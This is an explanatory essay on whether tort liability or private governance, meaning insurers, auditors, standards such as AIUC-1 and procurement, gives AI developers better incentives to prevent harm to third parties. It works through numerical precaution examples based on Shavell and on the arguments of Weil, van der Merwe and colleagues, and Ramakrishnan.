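# Tort Liability and Private Governance as Ways to Make AI Developers Safer

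## What tort liability and private governance are, and how each affects a developer's choices

Tort liability and private governance are two ways of getting companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) to take care. Tort liability is the legal duty to compensate people for wrongfully harming them, with or without a contract. Under private governance, bodies outside the state, such as insurers, auditors and standards organizations, set safety rules and check whether developers follow them. Lawyers and economists disagree about how far private governance can replace the threat of a lawsuit, and whether, if nobody could fine or sue developers, it would make them as careful as tort liability would.

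Much depends on whether the person harmed is the developer's customer. A company that buys an AI system can negotiate the price, ask for an audit report or choose another seller. A woman whose bank account is emptied by a criminal using the same system has none of these options, because she never dealt with the developer. Harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers is called third-party harm. Economists class it as an externality, or external cost, because it falls on people outside the sale and isn't included in the price. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, bases his case for suing AI developers on this point in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AXRP podcast.

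### The legal duty to pay for harm

In that interview, Weil defines a tort as roughly any civil wrong that isn't a breach of contract. Examples include car crashes, botched surgery and punches in the face. In the United States, most tort law is state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, lists its purposes as compensation, deterrence and punishment. The dispute over AI developers is mostly about deterrence. Ordinary damages are meant only to compensate the victim. For especially bad conduct, a court may add punitive damages to punish or deter.

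The usual basis for a claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, that she suffered a legally recognized injury, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, she has to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

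Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that the duty does not come from a contract. They imagine researchers who test a new model's capabilities by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines around the world. The owners of those machines could sue the developer even if they had never heard of it.

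In 1947, Judge Learned Hand gave a famous test for how much care is reasonable, which Shavell (2002) restates in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, times its size, L (B < PL). Few judges do this calculation explicitly, but the formula captures the comparison involved.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm they cause, no matter how much care they took. American courts apply it mainly to unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives or keeping wild animals. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing the most powerful AI models might conceivably qualify, though courts are slow to add new activities.

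Product liability is a seller's liability for injuries caused by a defective product, and it protects bystanders as well as buyers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) notes. Textbooks often classify it as strict liability because the victim need not prove carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mixture of strict liability and tests that closely resemble negligence, with the balance varying by state. They found in 2024 that courts mostly did not treat software as a "product" unless it came inside a physical one.

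Contractual liability is narrower because it arises from a promise, and in general only the people to whom the developer made the promise can enforce it. The developer made no promise to the owners of the machines that the worm wrecked, so they have none to enforce. Some AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses) to keep sales up.

Regulation enforced by fines differs from both tort liability and private governance. A legislature or agency writes the rule in advance, officials check for compliance, and a violator pays the government even if no one was hurt. In a tort case, a court decides after the harm what care was due, and any damages go to the victim. Economists have long compared the strengths of regulation and tort liability, and van der Merwe and colleagues would pick regulation if they had to choose.

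### What insurers, assurers and standards bodies do

A standards body describes good practice, such as which tests a developer should run before releasing a model or what records the developer should keep. One much-cited AI example, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary, though it comes from a government agency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law.

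An assurer is an auditor, evaluator or certifier that checks a developer's safety claims and reports on them. Certification often follows an audit and formally recognizes that the company meets a given benchmark. In one group of proposals, the state licenses private assurers called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which compete to certify that developers achieve safety outcomes the government chooses. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that letting developers pick their own assurers creates a conflict of interest. Weil would rather have insurers assess the risk, because they put their own capital behind the assessment.

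An insurer is distinctive because it takes a premium and promises to pay if a covered loss occurs, so misjudging a developer's safety costs it money. It can charge careful developers less, refuse to cover some risks, or make cover depend on conditions. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarizes a RAND panel that discussed proper documentation, testing and monitoring as such conditions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how safeguards that firms adopt to get cheaper premiums can become standard practice and then cost less to follow.

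### Where a private scheme gets its force

None of these bodies can fine anyone, so they affect a developer's choices only if ignoring them leads to some other loss. That loss can come from three sources.

Contracts are the most direct way to enforce private rules. An insurer can raise the premium or refuse a claim if the policyholder breaks the policy's conditions, and a large customer can require certification as a condition of purchase. But contracts bind only the parties that sign them. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* concedes that voluntary standards, similarly, apply only to developers that opt in. This concession carries more weight because Fathom has campaigned for private verification of AI.

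Reputation can influence a developer even without a contract. Auditors usually publish their results, and Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that publication gives companies a reason to keep the trust of investors, customers and regulators. The pressure on a developer depends on how much these groups care about the particular harm. Business customers care a great deal about leaks of their own data, but it is less obvious that they would change suppliers over harm to strangers.

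Law is the third source. A court or a statute can attach consequences to what a private body decides. In the United States this can happen without new legislation, because courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" because developers have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and committed themselves to NIST's standards. The reasoning is plausible, but court decisions don't yet establish it. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, and a plaintiff with evidence of negligence must still persuade a jury.

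A legislature can also deliberately link private governance to tort liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects a firm from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Developers certified by a licensed private body would escape all tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing their systems. How much care a certified developer took would then depend on how demanding its certifier was. A rebuttable presumption would protect developers less, because a court would assume that a certified firm took reasonable care only until the victim proved otherwise. Connecticut enacted a pilot in 2026 under which a state agency may approve up to five IVOs. According to LawAI's edition of Weil's article, their certificates would help a company in court without entirely shielding it.

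Purely private schemes rely only on contract and reputation, while combined schemes also draw on law. People who write about "market" solutions often fail to distinguish the two, especially when they discuss insurance. Insurance for a developer's own damaged servers would exist without tort law, but insurance for damages owed to strangers would not, because the developer would owe them nothing. Fathom says that liability rules are an exercise of public authority and that insurers cannot price AI risk without them. Anyone who argues that insurers can discipline developers over third-party harm is therefore arguing for a combined scheme, even if they present it as an alternative to the courts.

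### A developer choosing between three levels of safety spending

A numerical example shows how much the source of the pressure on a developer matters. It follows the pattern of a table in Shavell's accident-law text, but the figures are invented. An AI developer is about to release a system that might cause one accident, which would do $1bn of harm. The developer can spend nothing, $10m or $30m on safety, and more spending makes the accident less likely. Customers would bear 5% of the harm ($50m) and strangers would bear 95% ($950m).

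| Safety spending | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Society's total cost | Cost to a firm that answers only for customers' losses | Cost to a firm strictly liable for all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100m | $100m | $5m | $100m |
| $10m | 4% | $40m | $50m | $12m | $50m |
| $30m | 1% | $10m | $40m | $30.5m | $40m |

Expected harm is the chance of the accident times $1bn, and society's total cost is expected harm plus safety spending. The total is lowest when the developer spends $30m on safety. The last $20m of that spending reduces expected harm by $30m, so it is worthwhile.

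A firm that bears only its customers' losses would save $3m in expected losses by spending $10m on safety, or $4.5m by spending $30m, so it spends nothing. This can happen even if nobody at the firm is reckless or ill-informed, because 95% of the benefit of safety goes to people who have no claim against the firm. A firm that is strictly liable for all the harm faces the same costs as society, so it spends $30m.

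The general form comes from Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*. The firm chooses its safety spending, x, to minimize

x + p(x)·H

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending and H is the harm the firm must answer for. If H is the whole harm, the firm's best choice is also society's. If H is less, the firm tends to spend too little. In the example it moves from $0 to $10m once H passes about $167m, a sixth of the harm, and from $10m to $30m only once H passes about $667m, or two-thirds.

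Customers account for $50m of H. By those thresholds, if there were no fines and no lawsuits by strangers, each accident would have to cost the firm roughly another $617m in lost sales or investors' money before it chose the best level of spending. A very notorious accident might cost that much, but only if someone traced it to the developer.

Without a lawsuit, the firm bears even the $50m only if customers know how risky the product is, and so pay less for it or demand compensation in the contract. Shavell shows that when customers can observe each firm's risk, firms take the right amount of care toward them with no liability at all. When customers know only the average risk across the industry, a firm cannot charge more for being safer than its rivals, and without liability it takes no care. A competent assurer can fix this by letting buyers compare developers' risks, but it cannot make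 the price reflect the other $950m.

The formula Moreira Tomei and colleagues give for what an AI investment is worth to a company has the same limit. It is the expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, E(X) − λ·σ(X), where σ(X) is the spread of possible returns and λ is how much the company dislikes risk. They note that E(X) includes only private returns unless someone explicitly adds externalities. They do not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

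Insurance changes how the firm pays for H and leaves the size of H alone. Suppose an insurer can see what the firm spends on safety and charges exactly the expected payout. Its premium for the strictly liable firm is $100m, $40m or $10m, and with the safety spending added the firm is back at $100m, $50m or $40m, so it still spends $30m. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, gives the general result. For a firm that owes money only to customers, the premium is $5m, $2m or $0.5m, and no discount on a $5m premium will pay for $30m of precautions. This is the arithmetic behind the claim in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) that the extent of liability determines how far regulation by insurance can reach. (If the insurer cannot see the safety spending, there is also moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss.)

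A negligence rule can also lead the firm to spend $30m. Suppose a court treats spending $30m as reasonable care. A firm that spends that much owes nothing if the accident happens, so its cost is $30m, compared with $50m or $100m if it spends less and has to pay damages. But the result depends on what the court accepts as reasonable care. If the court had accepted $10m, perhaps because a voluntary industry standard specified no more, the firm would have stopped at $10m. In that case, whoever writes the standard may be deciding how much care the law requires.

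The two rules can also lead to different decisions about whether to release the system at all. Spending $30m on precautions still leaves $10m of expected harm. A strictly liable firm has to take that harm into account, whereas a careful firm under negligence can ignore it because it will never have to pay for it. Suppose a system would earn $35m before safety costs, and assume those earnings equal its value to society. Under negligence, the firm makes $5m and releases the system. Under strict liability, the firm would expect to lose $5m, so it doesn't release the system, which is also better for society. Shavell adds that negligence has this weakness with any conduct that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, and he gives research and development as an example.

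All of this assumes that the firm knows the probabilities, has $1bn to pay damages, and cares only about its average costs. It also assumes that every victim sues and that courts always find the cause. These assumptions fail in real cases. Nobody has a reliable p(x) for a new kind of AI system. A firm with less than $1bn is partly judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay all the damages a court could award and is not deterred by the part it cannot pay. The woman with the empty bank account may never learn that an AI system was involved. If the strictly liable firm in the example expected courts to trace only half of such accidents to it, its effective H would be $500m, and it would spend $10m on safety instead of $30m.

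## The case for making tort liability central

Supporters of tort liability know that some victims never sue and some firms cannot pay, but they still want it at the center of AI policy because it makes developers pay for harm to strangers. Such harm made up $950m of the $1bn in the precaution example. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) calls these external costs the core policy problem of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. One example is the risk that a system helps terrorists build a bioweapon. The textbook answer is to make whoever creates an external cost pay for it.

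A government could also do this with a tax. Weil thinks a tax suits climate change, because economists can estimate the damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he expects that victims will often be able to trace an injury to a particular system and the company behind it, but that a government couldn't set the tax rate because nobody can say how much risk a given decision by a developer adds. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, draws a similar contrast for pollution. An authority has to estimate the damage in advance to set a tax, whereas a court sets damages after the harm has happened.

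Liability also doesn't depend on an official knowing what a safe developer would do. The developer has to work that out, and any precaution that prevents harm reduces the damages it can expect to pay, whether or not a rule requires it. Suppose the developer in the precaution example has already spent $30m on safety. For another $3m it could build a new kind of monitoring that no standard mentions, which would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5% and so avoid $5m of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would build it. A developer that only has to follow a rulebook, or that has already met a court's idea of reasonable care, would gain nothing from the extra spending. This difference matters a great deal if, as Weil believes, nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe, because the most valuable precautions may not have been invented yet.

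A developer that expects to pay for strangers' losses has a reason to prevent them, even if those strangers have never heard of the company. The argument works best where a developer can reduce the danger while keeping most of the product's value. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* contrasts AI with guns, since nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers are already building safeguards against misuse.

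### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability works better than safety regulation: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. If I chop down a tree and it hits my neighbor's garage, liability does well on all four. No agency could know much about that tree, I can probably pay for a garage, and it is clear who did it. Liability does worse with asbestos, because a manufacturer can do more harm than it could ever pay for, and a patient may struggle to prove what caused an illness that appears decades later.

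Shavell puts three of the factors into a model. A firm subject only to liability chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

where p(x) is again the chance of an accident, h is the harm the accident would do, q is the chance that someone sues, and y is the firm's assets. The firm ignores any harm above y, and it discounts the rest by the chance of escaping suit. In the precaution example, a strictly liable firm with $800m in assets and an 80% chance of facing suit would act as if the $1bn accident cost $640m. That is just under the $667m at which it would choose the best level of care, so it would spend $10m instead of $30m.

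Regulation avoids this problem because a firm must meet the standard before it can operate, however little money it has. But the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm, which is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones. In Shavell's numerical example, accidents at different firms would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. Whether that standard works better than liability depends on the firms' assets and how likely they are to be sued.

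| Assets | Chance of suit | Better tool, if only one | Best standard when firms also face liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, liability already makes the more dangerous firms do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can relax the standard for the others. In the last case, liability is too weak to make any firm do so, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing.

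For frontier AI, the knowledge factor points toward liability. Even van der Merwe and colleagues, who prefer regulation, expect developers to know much more than the officials overseeing them. But firms can still underestimate a danger that the regulator understands, and Shavell extends his model to show that regulation can do better in that case. A government might, for instance, know more than a developer about what hostile states or terrorists could do with a model. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underrate the danger, and expected damages won't restrain a company that doesn't expect to cause harm.

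Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to use liability for accidents they can afford and regulation for catastrophes, though Weil would address catastrophes with punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance. So someone worried mainly about fraud or damaged computers has less reason to doubt that the threat of damages will deter developers than someone worried about pandemics.

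The chance of escaping suit is harder to judge, and on balance it favors regulation more than it did when Weil wrote in 2024. A worm that wrecks millions of machines will attract investigators. But a small loss spread over many people may not be worth suing over, and election interference may give nobody a legal claim. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make harm harder to trace. When a chatbot drafts an email, the user reads it and decides whether to send it. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes agents that run on a schedule, remember earlier sessions and send messages for their users across several apps, which produces long, branching and partly opaque chains of cause and effect.

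Legislation could close some of these gaps. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable and allow class actions, which help when many people each lose a little. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury. The bill would also ban forced arbitration and void contracts that require others to indemnify the developer, but none of its provisions would help a victim who never learns that AI was involved.

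Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation, though not by much for frontier AI. Courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful and careless firms alike. In Shavell's extreme case, proper care prevents every accident, so liability costs nothing to administer. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so inspecting them all need not cost much, and a single technical lawsuit can last for years.

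Together, the factors favor using both liability and regulation, as Shavell recommends when the threat of damages is weak but still has some effect. He would not let compliance with a standard protect a firm from liability, because the standard can be low only if liability pushes firms to exceed it. He also compares liability with *mandatory* regulation, which can make up for a firm's lack of assets because the firm must comply. Voluntary standards lack that advantage, so Shavell's argument for regulating catastrophic risks does not directly support replacing lawsuits with them.

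### Weil's argument for strict liability

Ordinary negligence provides only some of these benefits. Weil explains that if he runs someone over in his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. He expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. If OpenAI had done all the standard testing before releasing GPT-5, and a criminal then got around its safeguards to run a huge internet scam, OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his law review article, deciding not to build or release the system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution under current law.

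Weil raises a similar objection to a proposal from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California bill to regulate frontier AI, the company proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices and the shortfall materially contributed to it. But the company also wrote that best practices in AI safety were still the subject of original research. He replies that a developer could follow all of them and still have a dangerous system. It might then be right to wait for better techniques, but a company liable only for falling below current practice has little financial reason to wait.

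Strict liability would supply that reason. Weil wants to use the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which already covers explosives and wild animals. It mainly requires that an activity be uncommon and carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts also consider how valuable the activity is to society. As Weil summarizes it, the doctrine would apply to training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties, which would leave out most ordinary software.

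The fit is arguable. Few companies develop frontier models, so the activity is uncommon, but AI experts disagree about whether the danger remains high despite reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that courts typically refuse to impose strict liability on a manufacturer for a dangerous object that has left its control. That would seriously weaken claims over models that a developer has published for anyone to download. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps much more control, so a court might more readily compare it to someone blasting with dynamite than to the company that sold the dynamite. Weil's other route, a state statute, would avoid the question.

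Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compared the two rules by counting an activity's benefits as well as its costs. In the precaution example, only a strictly liable developer had to count the $10m of expected harm that remained after $30m of safety spending. Suppose a developer had five such systems ready, which would earn $60m, $50m, $42m, $38m and $33m before safety costs. A careful developer would release all five under negligence but only the first three under strict liability. If earnings reflect the systems' full value, society is better off without the other two.

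The main economic objection to strict liability is that a system's earnings may not reflect its full value. If the $38m system also produced $20m of benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, such as discoveries that other researchers used freely, strict liability would make society worse off by keeping it off the market. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about this for AI in general. Weil answers that the government should subsidize the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for the harm. In principle he's right, since excusing a developer from liability is an odd way to reward it for research. But officials would have to estimate the $20m, and they may be no better at that than at estimating risk.

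Court errors make the objection stronger. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013) that mistaken judgments make litigation unpredictable, which discourages firms from entering a market or innovating. They conclude that when society gains more from an activity than the firms do, safety standards set in advance can work better than lawsuits, and firms that comply should sometimes be exempt from liability altogether. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, observes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to tort claims. Weil thinks strict liability would reduce one kind of error because courts would no longer have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. They would still have to decide what caused the harm and put a monetary value on it.

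Legal scholars disagree about how broadly strict liability should apply to AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying it in every case. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, favors no-fault liability for physical injuries, including those from self-driving cars and medical AI. Weil's proposal is also selective, but it depends on how unpredictable and dangerous a system is, so it could cover a computer worm that causes no physical injuries.

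### Centerpiece or gap-filler

Weil's 2024 article was a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had given tort an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They want tort to fill the gap until the United States meaningfully regulates frontier AI, and to support regulation afterwards. They value it because it already applies, adapts to each case and is harder for industry to capture than a single agency. But they don't think it can replace regulation. They point to the problems of causation and huge losses, and argue that courts develop doctrine slowly, partly because most viable claims settle before judgment.

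The two sides are closer than the word "centerpiece" suggests. Both want legislatures to clarify or change tort law, and both accept that tort cannot deal with election interference. Weil would add direct regulation in some other cases, such as protecting models from theft by foreign governments, which developers may be unable to do alone. Another case is harm that a developer causes only indirectly, through its influence on other developers. For example, if Meta published a model, Chinese developers learned from it, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a system that hurt someone, no court would make Meta pay for the injury.

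Van der Merwe and colleagues favor regulation over liability as the main tool. They want every company that develops sufficiently powerful models to take certain precautions, whatever it thinks of its own risk. Weil, who favors liability, replies that a company expecting to pay for harm would take the obviously worthwhile precautions anyway. Where a precaution's value is harder to judge, he thinks regulators would require some that aren't worthwhile and miss some that are. For any given reduction in risk, he expects regulation to hold back innovation at least as much as liability would. Weil is also convinced of the case for strict liability, while van der Merwe and colleagues think the right mix of strict liability and negligence needs more study.

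Van der Merwe and colleagues mention the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 only as an example of a legislature changing liability by statute. The Act capped the liability of nuclear power companies and required them to carry insurance. Part of Weil's reply argues against using it as a model for AI, which Van der Merwe and colleagues had not proposed.

Weil has a better answer to the problem of slow courts. Developers change their behavior when they expect to have to pay, so a statute can work before anyone has won a case. To deal with overconfident developers, he would require them to buy insurance, so that a more cautious company has to agree before they can deploy a dangerous system. That may well work, but needing an insurer's approval to deploy is something like needing a license. Weil himself calls the approach a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation.

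Both arguments can stand, largely because they concern different versions of tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue persuasively that current tort law cannot be the main way to make AI developers safer, and Weil agrees that it does too little to deter the largest harms. He makes a good case that a reformed version could do much more. But one of tort law's main attractions as a way to fill gaps in regulation is that it already exists, and the reforms would give that up. If legislators must act anyway, they could write safety rules instead, or do both. Weil's plan has one practical advantage in the United States, because a single state can change its own tort law, whereas van der Merwe and colleagues think adequate regulation will probably need Congress.

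The underlying disagreement is about how companies respond to incentives. Basic safety rules add little if developers foresee the damages they might owe and act on them, but the rules matter a lot if competition or optimism leads developers to discount those damages. No frontier developer has faced strict liability yet, so there is no direct evidence of how they would respond to it.

Weil has continued to argue that liability should be central. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) answered the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation and thought it too early to rely on existing tort law. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains the concern that norms around AI are still forming and that judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in ways they don't intend. According to the description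 of The Cognitive Revolution's 2025 interview *Liability for AI Harms*, liability can adapt without new legislation. This is true of negligence but much less true of Weil's full plan. Harvard Law School's notice for his February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, still describes liability as the "central pillar" of AI governance.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, has become more critical of relying on tort. He is associate reporter of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI (Berkman Klein Center, *Ketan Ramakrishnan*), and courts often follow the institute's guidance, so his views may carry particular weight with judges. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence with qualifications but calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain important respects.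 He is especially troubled because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their systems. The 2024 article had already described how liability could discourage that work, because a company may avoid investigating a risk, or writing down what it finds, if a plaintiff could use the record to prove negligence.

Strict liability would remove much of this incentive, since the company would owe compensation whether or not it knew of the danger. Some would remain, because internal records could still help a victim show that the company's system caused the harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation is urgently needed, and that either government institutions or "credibly neutral third-party experts" should have the power to investigate developers and reduce the risks. Those experts could be private, but they would need legal authority to examine a company without its consent.

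## The case for relying on markets and voluntary standards

Ramakrishnan's experts would need the legal power to examine a company without its consent. Supporters of market solutions expect developers to agree to examination because an insurer, a large customer or an investor will insist on it. A developer that refuses then loses money without any official having to act. Moreira Tomei and colleagues call this market governance and want it alongside regulation. They expect it to increase sales as well as safety, since many businesses hesitate to use AI because they can't judge the risks.

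### Who asks what of a developer

Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe four mechanisms: insurance, auditing, procurement (the standards a buyer sets for its suppliers) and due diligence (the checks an investor makes before putting in money).

| Who applies the pressure | What they want from the developer | What the developer loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Facts about its systems, and particular safeguards | Affordable cover, or any cover |
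| Auditor | Access to records and systems | A certificate to show to customers and investors |
| Large customer | Products that meet its purchasing standards | The sale |
| Investor | Answers about finances, lawsuits, technology and risk controls | Capital, or a good price for its shares |

The auditor depends on the other three, because a developer has little reason to pay for an audit that nobody asks to see.

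Each mechanism has an example from another industry. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, owners installed new roofs to get better rates. Zoom was criticized for weak encryption when its use surged during the pandemic. It then hired two security firms to examine its systems and introduced end-to-end encryption. The US military's $916bn annual budget gives even foreign suppliers a strong reason to meet its safety and reporting rules. After the Deepwater Horizon accident of 2010 released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, BP's market value fell by $105bn, or 55%, and investors pressed the company to disclose its risks and operate more safely.

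These are good examples of companies responding to financial incentives, but they are weaker evidence that those incentives protect third parties. A new roof protects the landlord's own building, and Zoom's encryption protected Zoom's own users. BP harmed people who weren't its customers, but it paid $65bn in clean-up costs and legal settlements, and investors would have had much less to fear if the law had not held it liable. Procurement is more promising, because a government buyer can insist on safeguards that benefit the public even if they do nothing for the agency using the system. A private buyer has less reason to do so. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that smaller suppliers may not be able to afford to comply with demanding purchasing rules.

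### How far an investor's caution goes

The earlier formula for the value of an AI investment, E(X) − λ·σ(X), counts only private returns in E(X) unless someone adds the harm to third parties. But it also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the returns, σ(X), times the investor's dislike of risk, λ. A cautious firm might therefore spend more on safety than its expected losses justify, to make its returns more predictable.

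The precaution example shows roughly how cautious the firm would have to be. Suppose the firm answers only for its customers' $50m loss, and that this is the only uncertainty it faces. If an accident has probability p, the standard deviation of the loss is $50m × √(p(1−p)). The firm's cost is its safety spending, its expected loss, and λ times that standard deviation, added together.

| Safety spending | Standard deviation | Cost if λ = 0 | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 2 | Cost if λ = 4 |
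|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $15m | $5m | $20m | $35m | $65m |
| $10m | $9.8m | $12m | $21.8m | $31.6m | $51.2m |
| $30m | $5m | $30.5m | $35.5m | $40.4m | $50.4m |

With λ at 1, the firm still spends nothing. It spends $10m once λ passes about 1.3, and $30m, the best level for society, only once λ passes about 3.8. A firm that cautious would rather pay $62m for certain than run a 10% chance of losing $50m, which makes no sense because it would pay more than it could lose. So caution could plausibly get some firms to $10m, but not to $30m. Going from $10m to $30m reduces expected harm to strangers by $28.5m and to customers by only $1.5m, and the formula counts only the harm to customers.

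Moreira Tomei and colleagues also think λ is low during periods of AI hype, and that poor information can distort it further. They write this as

λ(I) = λ₀·e^(s·I)

where λ₀ is the investor's caution with full information, I is how much less the investor knows than the company, and s can be positive or negative. If s is positive, ignorance makes investors nervous. If it's negative, they become bolder than they would be if they knew the facts. Take investors whose λ would be 2 with full information, enough to make the firm in the table spend $10m. With I at 1 and s at −0.5, they act as if λ were 1.2, and the firm goes back to spending nothing.

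This is why the paper's main practical proposal is standardized disclosure about AI systems. Companies mostly don't have to publish such information, but 1,395 investors, who together manage $59tn, have endorsed United Nations principles that commit them to considering non-financial disclosures when they invest.

### From a written standard to a customer's contract

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, sells several of these mechanisms as a package. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15m from investors, including an Anthropic co-founder, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* The package is for AI agents and starts with a standard called AIUC-1.

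*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains how a standard like this could support an insurance market. The paper has a commercial interest behind it. Trout works at AIUC, which sells the kind of service the paper recommends, and co-authors Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani founded the company. Gabriel Weil and Markus Anderljung, who were on opposite sides of the argument about tort law, are also among the many co-authors, though they don't necessarily endorse every claim.

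The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls, and they are fairly specific. For example, to deal with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), a vendor has to use safeguards such as filters that check answers against source material and citations that users can see. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations.

The vendor decides which of its agents to submit for audit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and help to close them, and the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks. An accredited auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs. The agent also has to withstand thousands of hostile prompts, says Sensiba, an audit firm that sells these assessments.

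AIUC issues a certificate to a vendor that passes. The vendor then needs a new audit every year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

**The insurance price.** Trout and colleagues propose a formula for the premium:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss: what an incident costs, how often one happens per use, and how much the customer uses the agent. The next two adjust for the system's safeguards and the industry it works in. Accumulation is the risk that one fault affects many policyholders at once. Until insurers have enough claims data, Trout and colleagues would estimate probability from tests of how often the agent fails in normal use, and severity partly from how badly it fails under attack.

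Suppose a bank's AI customer-service agent handles a million conversations a year, one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, and each of those costs $50,000. The expected loss is $500,000. With a factor of 1.5 for finance, 1.2 for accumulation and a 10% profit margin, the premium is $1m. If strong safeguards earn the agent a system factor of 0.8, the premium falls to $800,000, so the vendor gains if the safeguards cost less than $200,000 a year. A 20% discount is realistic. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security, and that premiums for nuclear plants have varied by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports.

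A business customer can refuse to sign a contract with a vendor that has no certificate. Kvist compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security report that startups use to win the trust of large customers. An insurer can also write the standard into its policy. If the vendor lets its certificate lapse, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim.

Each step gives the vendor a reason to take the previous one seriously, and I don't see a comparable incentive in a mere promise to be careful.

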